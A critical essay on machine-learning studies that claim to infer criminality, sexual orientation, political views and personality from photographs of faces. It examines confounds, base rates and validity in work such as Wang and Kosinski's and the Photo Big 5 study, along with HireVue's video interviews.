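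For their own model, Wu and Zhang assumed a crime rate of 0.36 per cent, a detection rate of 89 per cent and a false alarm rate of 7 per cent. They calculated that a man the model flagged would have only a 4.39 per cent chance of breaking the law. They presented this figure to reassure journalists who had written about the dangers of their work, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of it. But at those rates, police using the model would suspect about 22 innocent men for every offender it flagged.

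### The Harrisburg announcement

In early May 2020, Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict whether someone was a criminal from a picture of their face, with "80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". According to Business Insider's *Researchers said their 'unbiased' facial recognition could identify potential future criminals* (2020), the developers were the professors Nathaniel Ashby and Roozbeh Sadeghian and a doctoral student, Jonathan Korn, who had served in the New York police. The university wanted the software to help police prevent crime. After an outcry, it deleted the announcement and said the researchers were revising their paper to address concerns.

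According to the announcement, Springer Nature, a large academic publisher, would publish the paper. In June the Coalition for Critical Technology published an open letter asking Springer Nature to withdraw it. VICE reported that more than 1,000 people signed the letter, including researchers at Harvard, MIT, Google and Microsoft. The coalition also wanted the publisher to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality and, according to IFLScience, to acknowledge that it had encouraged such research.

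The signatories argued that nobody could build an unbiased version, because the courts and police who produce the data treat people of colour more harshly. Taking every picture with the same camera would remove the confound in the photographs but not this bias, which is in the labels.

Springer Nature said it would not publish the paper and that the book series editor had rejected it after peer review, about a week before the letter appeared. If so, the letter did not cause the rejection, although the outcry in May might have influenced it.

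### A retraction for another reason

Hashemi and Hall's paper had already passed peer review, so the remaining control was retraction. *Retraction Note* (Hashemi and Hall, 2020) gives only one reason, that they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using human biometric data. Both agreed to the retraction. Journals have also withdrawn papers on recognising ethnicity from faces because consent or approval was missing.

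Ethics approval matters, but the note does not mention the mugshots, the Kodak camera or the 97 per cent figure. A reader of the note alone could reasonably conclude that the method worked and that the researchers had only failed to get approval. Another team could get approval and repeat the experiment with the same flaw.

Bowyer and colleagues propose that journals reject any paper that claims to predict labels from images if all the images with one label come from one source and all those with the other label come from a different source. A reviewer could apply this rule without knowing anything about criminology or inspecting the model, and it would have excluded both Hashemi and Hall's paper and Wu and Zhang's.

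The rule would also catch mistakes in other fields. In one collection used to develop software that recognises parents and children, each related pair came from a single photograph. A crude comparison of colour, with no analysis of the faces, beat several published methods. The rule would not catch biased labels, because a police department could supply both sets of photographs and still have arrested people unfairly.

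### Beyond the reach of journals

Wu and Zhang posted their paper in an online archive that does not use peer review, so no journal could reject or retract it. Companies don't need to publish at all. Faception, an Israeli start-up, advertised software to identify terrorists and paedophiles by their faces. When Undark asked how the software worked and what data the company had used to train it, for the article *Facing Facts* (2017), chief executive Shai Gilboa cited trade secrets. He said the company had repeatedly proved that it did not measure colour or race.

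Journals also don't control consumer apps, or chatbots that will attribute crimes to a person based on their face. In *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, published by the McGill Office for Science and Society, the science writer Jonathan Jarry describes trying an app that claims to read character. It assigned him the personality of a bear, then that of a horse after he took a second photograph in the same clothes and lighting, but smiling.

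Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student at MIT, told Undark he would rather academics did such research openly than have a private company do it and sell the result to the police. Openness helped in these cases, since Bergstrom and West found the smiles by studying pictures that Wu and Zhang had published. Nobody outside Faception could check its software in the same way. Clare Garvie of Georgetown Law worried that papers in respected journals would lend support to companies like Faception. Both concerns are reasonable, and journals can partly address them by requiring researchers to disclose their data and by rejecting work that fails a basic test.

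A company may not need good papers to make a sale. When Undark questioned Faception's claims, Gilboa supplied several studies, including some on facial symmetry and personality and one on where different personality types live, but none tested whether his software could recognise a terrorist.

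## Sexual orientation and political views predicted from photographs

Studies that predict sexual orientation and political views are harder to dismiss than the criminality studies because the people in the photographs supplied the labels themselves, often on the same website as their pictures. Several teams have also trained software that does better than chance.

Arguments about this research often conflate three claims: that photographs contain a pattern that predicts the trait; that the pattern comes from the biology of the face rather than from how people groom, pose and photograph themselves; and that it is acceptable to use the pattern. A study can show that the pattern exists without showing what causes it or whether anyone should act on it.

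### Wang and Kosinski's dating photographs

Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University caused an uproar in September 2017, when The Economist reported that their software could detect sexual orientation. Their paper, *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (2018), used public photographs from an American dating website. According to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, they started with 130,741 pictures and kept 35,326, showing 14,776 people, with equal numbers of gay and straight people and of men and women. All the people were white, and the labels came from their own profiles.

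They fed the pictures to VGG-Face, a face recognition program that turns each face into 4,096 numbers. They compressed these numbers and used them to train a logistic regression, the same simple kind of classifier as in the example of the lawyers and teachers. They also tested human judges, and a model that used only the outline of the face. These were the AUCs:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Software, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
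| Software, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Software, outline of the face only | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Wang and Kosinski reported that, on average, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They linked these differences to the prenatal hormone theory, according to which male fetuses that get too little androgen, and female fetuses that get too much, tend to grow up attracted to their own sex. Androgens also shape the face, so if the theory is right, gay people's faces should be less typical of their sex.

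To test this, they trained a second classifier to tell men from women and used its estimate of how likely a face was to be a woman's as a measure of femininity. Gay men scored as more feminine than straight men, and lesbians as less feminine than straight women. But the second classifier, like the first, learned from photographs, so a high score could reflect eye make-up or a smile as well as a narrow jaw.

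### What 91 per cent means

The 91 per cent figure is the AUC for men with five photographs each, so it measures how often the classifier correctly picks the gay man from a pair in which one man is gay and the other is straight. Picking gay men out of a population is harder, because the men don't come in pairs already known to contain exactly one gay man.

Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, an online reply to critics last updated in 2022, work through a more realistic case. They take 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and rank them by the software's score from five photographs each:

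| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 |

A hundred men chosen at random would include only about seven gay men, so the software does much better than chance. But more than half of the hundred men it ranks highest are straight, and 23 gay men are missing from that group. Low base rates cause the same problem in searches for criminals in a crowd. The results would be worse with one photograph per man. An AUC of 0.81 would put only about 30 gay men in the top hundred, if gay and straight men's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

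Some critics objected that a program that called everyone straight would be right about 93 per cent of the time. Kosinski and Wang agree, but fairly point out that such a program would never identify any gay people. Their comparison of the software's accuracy with that of mammograms is less convincing, because a doctor can follow up a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, and there is no comparable test for a man whom software has labelled gay.

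### Glasses, eyeshadow and camera angles

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov argued that the software was mostly detecting style. They began with the average faces that Wang and Kosinski had published. The average straight woman appeared to wear eyeshadow, unlike the average lesbian, and the average gay man wore glasses.

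They then asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexuality. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule that used only answers about eyeshadow picked the lesbian 63 per cent of the time. Adding six questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised this to 70 per cent, almost the same as the software's 71 per cent from one photograph. Height alone gave 51 per cent. The essay gives no comparable figure for men, for whom the software had been more accurate.

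The survey also offered simpler explanations for differences that Wang and Kosinski had attributed to hormones. They had suggested that gay men's fainter beards might reflect low exposure to androgens before birth. Among men under 31, those attracted to women were 75 per cent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache than those attracted to men, but men in their forties who were attracted to men had just as much facial hair. The effects of low exposure before birth are unlikely to wear off by the age of forty, but fashions differ between generations. Wang and Kosinski had also linked straight men's darker skin to testosterone, but straight men in the survey were 29 per cent more likely to work outdoors, so sun exposure could explain the difference.

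Differences in face shape are harder to explain by style, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that camera angle could account for the differences in jaws and foreheads that Wang and Kosinski had found. A picture taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. They suspected that straight men often photograph themselves from below, straight women from above, and gay people from straight ahead.

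Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face learned to recognise people across many photographs, so it concentrates on fixed features. But it also picks up expression and head position. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite experiments by Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, who used the numbers VGG-Face produces to distinguish happy from neutral expressions with 92 per cent accuracy, and to pick out every face turned to the right in a set of 576 images.

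This evidence showed that style and camera angle could explain much of the result, but not how much of it they did explain. A survey of what people wear can't show which parts of a photograph the software used.

### What the replications found

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, tested some of these explanations in *A Replication Study* (2019). He trained similar models on 20,910 dating photographs of people from many countries. His version of the VGG-Face model could again predict orientation from one photograph, but this time it did better on women (AUC of 0.77) than on men (0.68).

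To keep the models from using glasses or beards as clues, he selected photographs in which equal shares of gay and straight men had them. The AUC for men fell only slightly, to 0.67 in each case. He also ran the models on six photographs of Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, who had each posed once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. Each model gave each person the same label in both poses. Six pictures of three people are very little evidence, but the test with thousands of men shows that the software could predict orientation without relying on beards or glasses.

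Leuner's evidence on camera angle is weaker. He found only small correlations, at most 0.16, between sexual orientation and the tilt of the head, but he had already excluded photographs in which the head was tilted up or down by more than ten degrees. He also checked each angle separately, although a model could combine them.

His most surprising result was that a model predicted sexual orientation from heavily blurred photographs about as well as another model did from the shape of the face. He blurred each photograph into a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, in which nobody could make out a jaw or a nose. The model trained on these grids had an AUC of 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, compared with 0.62 and 0.72 for the model that used only the positions of facial features.

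Some of that colour signal may have come from the websites. All the straight people in Leuner's sample came from one dating site, but more than nine in ten of the pictures he downloaded of gay people came from two others, one for gay men and one for lesbians. He suggests that sites may compress images differently and leave traces that a model can detect. This problem is close to the flaw in the mugshot study. A journal that applied Bowyer and colleagues' rule strictly might have sent his thesis back. Wang and Kosinski's main sample came from a single website, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

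In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang masked dating photographs until only a thin border of background was left. The border alone still predicted orientation better than chance, and so did three numbers giving the average brightness of the red, green and blue in a picture. Gay men uploaded brighter pictures than straight men, and gay people wore glasses in their pictures more often than straight people did.

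Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. The studies do support the existence of a signal, but they do little to support the hormone explanation. Prenatal hormones cannot explain a signal in the background of a photograph, such as wallpaper. Wang and Kosinski had treated the outline of the face as their best evidence of biology because it is so hard to alter, but it was among the weakest predictors in Leuner's photographs, where the eyes predicted best. Bone structure may still contribute. Testing this would require photographing gay and straight people under identical conditions, an approach Kosinski later used to study political views.

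### Political views in a million profile pictures

In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), Kosinski applied much the same method to photographs of 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Most of the pictures came from a dating site and the rest from Facebook. Given photographs of one liberal and one conservative American from the dating site, the software identified which was which 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for people on similar tasks.

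In America, older people, men and white people are more likely to be conservative, and a photograph shows all three traits. When Kosinski compared only people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell by about 3.5 percentage points on average, so most of the signal came from something other than these traits. He also left out roughly half of the dating site's users, who had called themselves centrists, chosen some other label or said they didn't know. The software was therefore separating self-described liberals from self-described conservatives, which is easier than placing everyone on a political scale.

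Kosinski then tested visible clues one at a time on the Facebook pictures. The angle of the head gave 58 per cent accuracy, facial expression 57 per cent, and glasses and facial hair 51 to 52 per cent. Liberals tended to face the camera more directly. Together, the clues gave 59 per cent, against 73 per cent for the full model. He thought that better measurements of such temporary features might explain the whole result. When an interviewer for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021) raised the comparison with physiognomy, he answered that "we're not really talking about faces here", because photographs contain so much besides the face.

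A model meant to predict political views from faces can easily rely on other parts of a photograph. In *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023) used pictures of about 3,300 Danish local election candidates. They cropped the pictures around the face and converted them to greyscale, since Danish parties use red and blue. They then made heat maps, which show the parts of an image that a model relies on, and found that for men it relied partly on shirt collars. After they cropped the men's pictures again to remove the collars, the model was right 61 per cent of the time for both sexes.

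### Faces without expressions

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, tried to remove every cue except the face from the photographs. They used laboratory portraits of 591 people, average age 22, recruited at a private American university. Everyone wore a black T-shirt, took off their jewellery and pulled back their hair. Men shaved off facial hair, and people wearing make-up removed it with face wipes until the wipes came away clean. They sat upright against a plain background, looked straight at the camera, breathed out slowly and relaxed their faces.

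Each person also answered five questions about voting and political attitudes, and Kosinski and colleagues combined the answers into one score. They removed the part of the score that age, sex and ethnicity could predict. Then they predicted each person's remaining score with a model trained on everybody else. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.22, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.30. Adding age, sex and ethnicity back raised the correlation to 0.31.

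Kosinski and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.22 with how well job interviews predict success at work. The square of 0.22 is about 0.05, so the face accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in people's political scores. They equate the earlier study's 72 per cent accuracy with a correlation of 0.38, and by the same conversion 0.22 is about 62 per cent. Standardising the pictures may have removed much of the signal, but the training sample was also about two thousand times smaller, which would lower accuracy.

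The claim that humans did equally well, with a correlation of 0.21, is less certain. A single rater's guesses had a correlation of 0.02, no better than chance. Accuracy rose as Kosinski and colleagues averaged more raters, and peaked at 0.21 with eleven per face. Only 145 faces had that many ratings, and the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.36. With thirteen raters and 59 faces, the correlation fell to 0.02. The steady rise up to eleven suggests that the raters did see something, but 0.21 is the highest figure in a very noisy series.

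A better check was to run the model on official portraits of 3,401 American, British and Canadian politicians. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.13 with party, and the correlation was positive for men and women, for Black and white politicians, and for smiling and unsmiling faces. If the model had only learned quirks of one photography session, it should have failed on these pictures.

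The researchers could identify only one facial difference with any confidence. Among the white participants, liberals had slightly smaller lower faces, with a correlation of 0.14. Skin colour, eye colour and the traces of facial expression that software could detect did not predict political views.

Kosinski and colleagues controlled posing strictly, but they accept that small differences in head position may have played some part, and suggest three-dimensional scans as a better control. Their heat map also shows that the model relied partly on the eyebrows, and removing make-up does not restore the natural shape of plucked eyebrows.

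Even a perfectly controlled portrait can't show that a difference is inborn. Kosinski and colleagues describe three ways faces and politics might become linked. People may treat someone with a large jaw as dominant until he becomes so, and dominance is associated with conservatism. Genes, hormones or conditions in childhood may affect both the face and the mind. Habits may also change the face, as when years of smiling leave wrinkles or a healthy diet improves the skin. The 2024 study is good evidence that some of the political signal is in the face itself, but it doesn't show which of these processes put it there.

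### Accepting the pattern, doubting the explanation

Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, give the most developed philosophical critique of this kind of research. They question "the validity of interpretations lent to these patterns", without denying that the software is accurate or that it works on new photographs. They argue that any large dataset contains regularities, some of which come from how people collected and labelled the data. Researchers who find a regularity therefore still have to rule out rival explanations before they offer their own. For an early version of this objection, they quote Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century opponent of physiognomy. He asked whether, if a flat nose meant *schadenfreude*, a man would feel it when somebody pressed his nose flat.

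Their criticism applies well to the hormone explanation. Andrews and colleagues quote a preprint in which Wang and Kosinski wrote that their results "provide strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory. In their later note, Kosinski and Wang say the study was never about the origins of sexual orientation, and that agreement with the theory instead supports the software. They call this agreement perhaps the most important evidence that the software was responding to faces and not something else in the pictures. This is circular if the theory and the results are each used as evidence for the other. A theory and a measurement can reasonably support each other when no rival theory predicts the same measurement, but here a rival theory does predict it. If lesbians wear less make-up and smile less for the camera, as Kosinski and Wang say they did in these pictures, a classifier would rate their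 photographs as less feminine regardless of their hormone exposure before birth.

Andrews and colleagues also say that none of the studies they criticise establishes construct validity. This seems too sweeping if it refers to the labels. People's own reports of their orientation are a much better guide to it than an arrest is to criminality, and answers to the five political questions in the 2024 study agreed closely with one another and with people's party preferences. The criticism does apply to "femininity", the measure on which the biological argument depended.

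### Publishing as a warning

Two American gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called Wang and Kosinski's study "junk science", according to KQED. Kosinski and Wang reply that they were trying to protect gay people. They say that the result terrified them and that they thought hard about whether to publish it. Companies had already patented software for reading intimate traits from faces, and billions of photographs were easy to obtain. Kosinski and Wang used only free, widely available tools, so they believe they warned gay people of a danger without giving anything new to those who might harm them. Kosinski says an earlier warning of his worked, and that Facebook stopped making users' "Likes" public by default within weeks of his 2013 paper on what they revealed.

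The risk to privacy shouldn't depend on whether the signal comes from hormones or grooming, as Kosinski and Wang also say. Dawei Wang thinks the signal comes at least partly from how people present themselves, and he is just as worried about the risk. Since blurring or masking a picture doesn't hide the signal, he wants companies and governments to take responsibility for protecting people. The European Union has since banned some systems that infer sexual orientation or political opinions from biometric data.

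Leuner reports Todorov's worry that merely discussing whether software can detect gay people could encourage repressive governments to try it, even if the method doesn't work. At least eight countries punished homosexual acts with death when Leuner was writing. Police in one of those countries could use a list like Kosinski and Wang's top hundred, which contained 47 gay men and 53 straight men, to do great harm to both groups.

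The accuracy a user needs depends on who bears the consequences of mistakes. A correlation of 0.22 is far too weak for an employer to determine how an applicant votes. A political campaign sending out a million advertisements could still profit from it, because each wrong guess costs the campaign almost nothing. Kosinski and colleagues cite mass persuasion as an example of the danger, and it is a more plausible use of such weak predictions than identifying individuals' views.

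The warning about sexual orientation matters most for people who hide theirs, but Wang and Kosinski, like Leuner, trained and tested their software on people who had declared it. If the software relies mainly on self-presentation, a man who conceals that he is gay may also avoid the cues it uses, and it would tend to miss him, whereas he couldn't hide cues in his bone structure. The cause of the signal therefore does matter for privacy, and accuracy on openly gay people doesn't establish how accurately the software would identify those who conceal their orientation.

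## Personality scores from photographs and video in hiring

Large employers screen thousands of applicants, so even a weak clue to character could be worth money to them. Many already use personality questionnaires, but applicants can guess which answers will help them get the job. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2026), the economists Guenzel, Kogan and two colleagues studied a substitute that needs only a photograph. They used software to score personality from the LinkedIn pictures of about 96,000 people with American MBA degrees, then compared the scores with the graduates' business schools, pay and job moves.

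The scores cover the standard Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). Guenzel and colleagues call their version the "Photo Big 5". The name implies that the software measures the same traits as a personality questionnaire, but a link between the scores and pay isn't enough to show that it does.

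### The software and its training data

The software came from a mostly Moscow-based team with ties to two companies, AIPictor and BestFitMe. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social network advertisements and offered each a free personality report. The volunteers answered 75 questions about themselves and uploaded photographs, which were supposed to show a neutral expression and no make-up. After discarding careless answers and unusable pictures, the team had 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people.

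One neural network, trained to tell faces apart, reduced each photograph to 128 numbers. Another learned to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers, with separate versions for men and women. Kachur and colleagues then tested the software on 1,245 people they had left out of the training data. The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.14 for openness in women to 0.36 for conscientiousness in men, and averaged 0.24. Given two people at random, software with that average correlation would pick the one with the higher score on a trait 58 per cent of the time.

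Kachur and colleagues point out that strangers who meet a person judge personality no better than the software does, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.29, while relatives and colleagues reach 0.30 to 0.49. They concede that the software "can hardly replace traditional personality measures". They also can't separate the shape of a face from the angle, the lighting and the other choices people make when they photograph themselves.

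Andrews and colleagues, the critics of the sexual orientation study, object that Kachur and colleagues treated accuracy as evidence that facial structure reveals personality. The objection is right about the paper's bolder claims, such as "solid evidence" that all five traits are associated with facial cues. But Andrews and colleagues also quote the phrase "a potential biological basis" as if it referred to the link between faces and personality. Kachur and colleagues were discussing why the five predicted traits correlated so strongly with one another, and they also suggested picture quality as an explanation.

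### Do the scores behave like personality?

Guenzel and colleagues used a later version of the software, trained on 128,453 people. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* complained that none of the graduates in the LinkedIn sample had taken a personality test, so nobody could tell whether their scores were right. Guenzel and colleagues partly answer this in slides for a talk, where they compare photo scores with survey results for 544 men and 380 women from leading MBA programmes. The correlations averaged 0.17 for men and 0.19 for women. The photo scores therefore accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in the survey scores, and using them to guess which of two people scored higher on the survey would be right about 55 per cent of the time.

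Surveys aren't a perfect measure of personality either. According to the slides, people's behaviour in psychological tasks seldom correlates above 0.3 with their questionnaire answers. A low correlation between the software's scores and survey answers could therefore mean that each captures a different part of the same trait.

The scores are fairly stable. For 273 students, the software gave similar scores to a LinkedIn picture and a student directory picture taken eight years earlier on average. This shows that the software is responding to something lasting about a person or how they are photographed, though not necessarily to conscientiousness.

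Comparing the published correlations between traits gives a further reason for doubt. These are the figures for men:

| Pair of traits | Russian volunteers, questionnaire | Russian volunteers, software | MBA graduates, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | −0.12 | −0.40 | 0.64 |

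Agreeable men tended to be conscientious among the volunteers, but among the MBA graduates, the men whom the software rated as agreeable tended to get low scores for conscientiousness. Business schools select their students and the software had been retrained, which could explain some difference, but it is hard to see how selection alone could reverse all three relationships so strongly. The women's scores fit the questionnaires better, although the correlation between extraversion and neuroticism was −0.40 in the questionnaires and 0.24 in the graduates' photo scores. Guenzel and colleagues call the correlations among their scores consistent with the earlier study and do not discuss the reversals.

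### How much pay the scores explain

The pay figures are also estimates. Revelio Labs, which supplied the LinkedIn data, infers pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, without seeing anyone's actual salary. The study can therefore show that people with certain faces get jobs that usually pay more, but not whether one of two people in the same post negotiated a better salary.

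In their 2025 draft of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel and colleagues weighted the five traits by how well each predicted pay. They then compared the fifth of graduates with the most "desirable" combination of traits with the fifth who had the least. This was the gap in pay in the first job after the MBA, as they added controls:

| Controls | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
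| Plus race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Plus attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Plus age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Plus business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The controls were attractiveness, as estimated by software, and features of the photograph, including blur, glasses, facial expression and apparent age. For men, they removed more than half of the gap. Without them, a man's personality may have counted as "desirable" in large part because he looked good in the picture.

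Guenzel and colleagues compare the final gaps with the pay gap between Black and white graduates, which was 3.5 per cent for men and 7.3 per cent for women after the same controls. They also equate the gaps with moving up 9 places in the business school rankings for men, or 12 for women. These comparisons make the scores seem powerful because they use the difference between the two ends of the scale, while most graduates fall somewhere in between.

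The share of the variation in pay is a better guide to what the score reveals about one applicant. In a bell curve, the top and bottom fifths average 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 8.4 per cent implies that predicted pay has a standard deviation of 3 per cent. Judging by the quartiles in the draft, men's actual pay has one of about 52 per cent. The scores therefore account for roughly

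(3 ÷ 52)² = 0.3 per cent

of the variation in men's pay. The same calculation gives 0.7 per cent for women, and about 0.1 per cent for both sexes after all the controls.

The comparison with attractiveness also needs adjusting, because the two figures cover different ranges. Guenzel and colleagues report that a man who is one standard deviation more attractive earns 1.4 per cent more, and call this substantially smaller than the 4.3 per cent for personality, which spans 2.8 standard deviations. Over that range, attractiveness would be worth about 3.9 per cent, almost as much as personality. For women, the personality figure remains clearly larger, at 4.7 per cent against 2.0.

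The researchers defend using such weak predictors by pointing out that employers already rely on similar ones. Business school rank also explains little of the variation in pay, yet recruiters use it because they have few better clues. The photo scores correlated only weakly with grades and admission test scores, so they could add to what an employer already knows. Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on an economics blog, praises the paper.

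The scores also predicted which business school people attended. After controls, the top and bottom fifths differed by 2.6 places in the school rankings for men and 6.6 for women. But the meaning of "desirable" changes with the outcome, and extraversion counted against a graduate for school rank but in favour for pay. Because the researchers choose the weights that best fit each outcome, the method will produce a gap even from noise, especially in a small sample. Among 217 women at leading schools, they report a pay gap of about 16 per cent, although none of the five traits was a statistically significant predictor.

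### Personality, or other people's reactions to a face?

Suppose Anna and Beth give identical answers to a personality questionnaire, but interviewers think Anna looks more diligent and make her better offers. Software that has picked up on the same facial features gives her a higher score for conscientiousness. Her salary then appears to confirm the score, which predicts her pay correctly but doesn't measure how hard she works.

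This is a problem of construct validity, which a questionnaire could help test for. If personality explains the link between photo scores and pay, photo scores should predict little about pay among people with the same questionnaire scores, except through aspects of personality that the questionnaire misses. If they still predicted pay just as well, something else, such as interviewers' reactions, would probably explain the link. The 924 students with survey results would allow a small version of this test. Another option would be to have strangers rate the faces for diligence or competence and control for those ratings.

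Guenzel and colleagues don't test the explanation directly. They suggest that genes, hormones and other people's perceptions might each link faces to personality, and leave it to others to find out which are at work. In a footnote, they place the question of how others perceive a person's personality outside the paper's scope. Controlling for attractiveness and race removes two of the things interviewers may react to. But a face can look reliable without being attractive, and Gizmodo notes that race, age and attractiveness were all inferred.

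In the same study, conscientiousness and extraversion had the strongest positive links with men's pay, much as they do with job performance in older questionnaire research. The photo scores also predicted how much pay grew over the next five years, while attractiveness did not. By then an employer has seen the person's work, so first impressions should count for less. The pay growth results are mixed, though, because conscientiousness predicted faster growth for men and slower growth for women.

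The 2026 version adds that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits, and earn more when their traits match the job. One would expect this if the scores measure personality, but also if recruiters for sales jobs prefer faces that look outgoing and recruiters for accounting jobs prefer faces that look careful.

Another, simpler possibility is that the men's jobs affected their photographs. The men looked 34 on average in their LinkedIn pictures but had finished their MBAs at 30, so many of the pictures probably date from after the first job. A well-paid consultant can afford a good photographer and may have learned how consultants pose. Controlling for blur and facial expression removes only part of these effects.

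If employers' reactions explain the link, using the scores would build those reactions into hiring. *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy* (2022) makes this argument about another algorithm, which rated the trustworthiness of faces in portraits. Even if such software captures only how people perceive a face, it makes their bias systematic. An employer would then have data showing that people with high scores do well, because earlier employers had favoured the same faces.

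### The researchers' own warnings

Guenzel and colleagues write that nobody should take their study as support for using the scores in hiring. They call the technique statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". Statistical discrimination means judging a person by the average of people who share some visible characteristic, in this case facial features that the person can hardly change.

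Their main worry is the choice between people of the same race and sex, which they find harder to justify. A developer can adjust software so that each group passes at the same rate, but if an employer rejects one white man in favour of another because of his face, equal pass rates do not protect him. They argue that this violates his autonomy and weakens his reason to improve, since a man who trains himself to be more organised may look the same afterwards. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, that such growth could be overlooked "simply because it doesn't show up on someone's face".

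These warnings are sound, but they assume that the software can measure personality. A more basic objection is that an employer learns nothing about an applicant from a score that reflects the camera angle. The applicant could also change his score by changing the picture, which would undermine the claim that photographs are harder to manipulate than questionnaires. Gizmodo criticized the decision to do the research at all, saying that the researchers had concluded that the technique was discriminatory "and then did it anyway".

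### HireVue's video interviews

HireVue, a company in Utah, had already sold facial analysis to employers. Applicants recorded answers to set questions, and software assessed their words, speech and facial movements, such as smiling or furrowing the brow. According to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, the software had assessed more than a million candidates for over 100 employers. The company attributed 10 to 30 per cent of a candidate's score to facial expressions and the rest to language, according to EPIC's *In re HireVue*.

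Unlike the Photo Big 5, HireVue's models were built from data on an employer's top performers and analysed movement more than the shape of the face. A model that predicts job performance directly does not need a personality score. But someone has to decide who the top performers are, and a manager who likes cheerful people may rate them highly for being cheerful. A model trained on those ratings would favour applicants who smile.

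In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to act against HireVue. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC accused HireVue of deceiving the public by denying that it used facial recognition. The FTC had defined that term broadly enough to include analysing a face for expression or emotion, so it could apply to HireVue's software even though the software did not need to identify anyone. EPIC also called the assessments unfair because candidates could not see their scores, learn how the software produced them or effectively challenge them. The FTC confirmed to Bloomberg Law that it had received the complaint but declined to comment further.

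HireVue stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The company's internal research had found that facial analysis no longer added much as language analysis improved. Lindsey Zuloaga, the chief data scientist, said that people's words and facial expressions usually agree, although smiling correlated somewhat with performance in certain customer-facing jobs. The chief executive, Kevin Parker, said the feature "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". EPIC (2021) drew attention to the public outcry. The feature's small benefit and the public opposition probably both contributed to the decision.

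HireVue also published the results of an outside audit, which found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue had thousands of customised models, but the auditors examined one representative use, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and said this was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms.

### What employers use now

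HireVue kept the video interview and continued to analyse speech. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company still used intonation. Parker said the software mainly assessed a transcript of the answers and did not analyse accent. Zuloaga said pauses and tone were small factors that the company was reviewing for bias. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics and former human resources manager, told SHRM that neither tone of voice nor choice of words has a credible causal link with success at work. Her objection is stronger for tone, because an employer can read a transcript and judge whether the applicant answered the question, but cannot similarly check what a pause meant.

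Other employers use games and tasks to assess personality. Guenzel and colleagues give the example of Pymetrics, now part of the assessment company Harver. Employers including Bain, BCG and JP Morgan have used its tests, and applicants can find instructions online for getting a desirable result. Guenzel and colleagues wrote in 2026 that employers were increasingly using photo-based scores in screening. The number of employers doing so is hard to establish because vendors keep their algorithms secret and disclosure rules vary by place. An employer may not need a specialist vendor, since some general-purpose chatbots will assess a stranger's competence from a photograph.

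## Chatbots that judge and alter faces

An employer can now get an opinion on an applicant's face from a chatbot, without buying a face-reading product. A recruiter can upload two portraits and ask which person would make the better manager. The best-known chatbots run on vision-language models, which are general-purpose AI models that take images and text. Some also produce images.

Kachur and colleagues used photographs and questionnaire answers from more than 12,000 people to train their software to score personality. Chatbots learned to associate faces with character from ordinary training data, presumably without their developers intending it.

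### Where the associations come from

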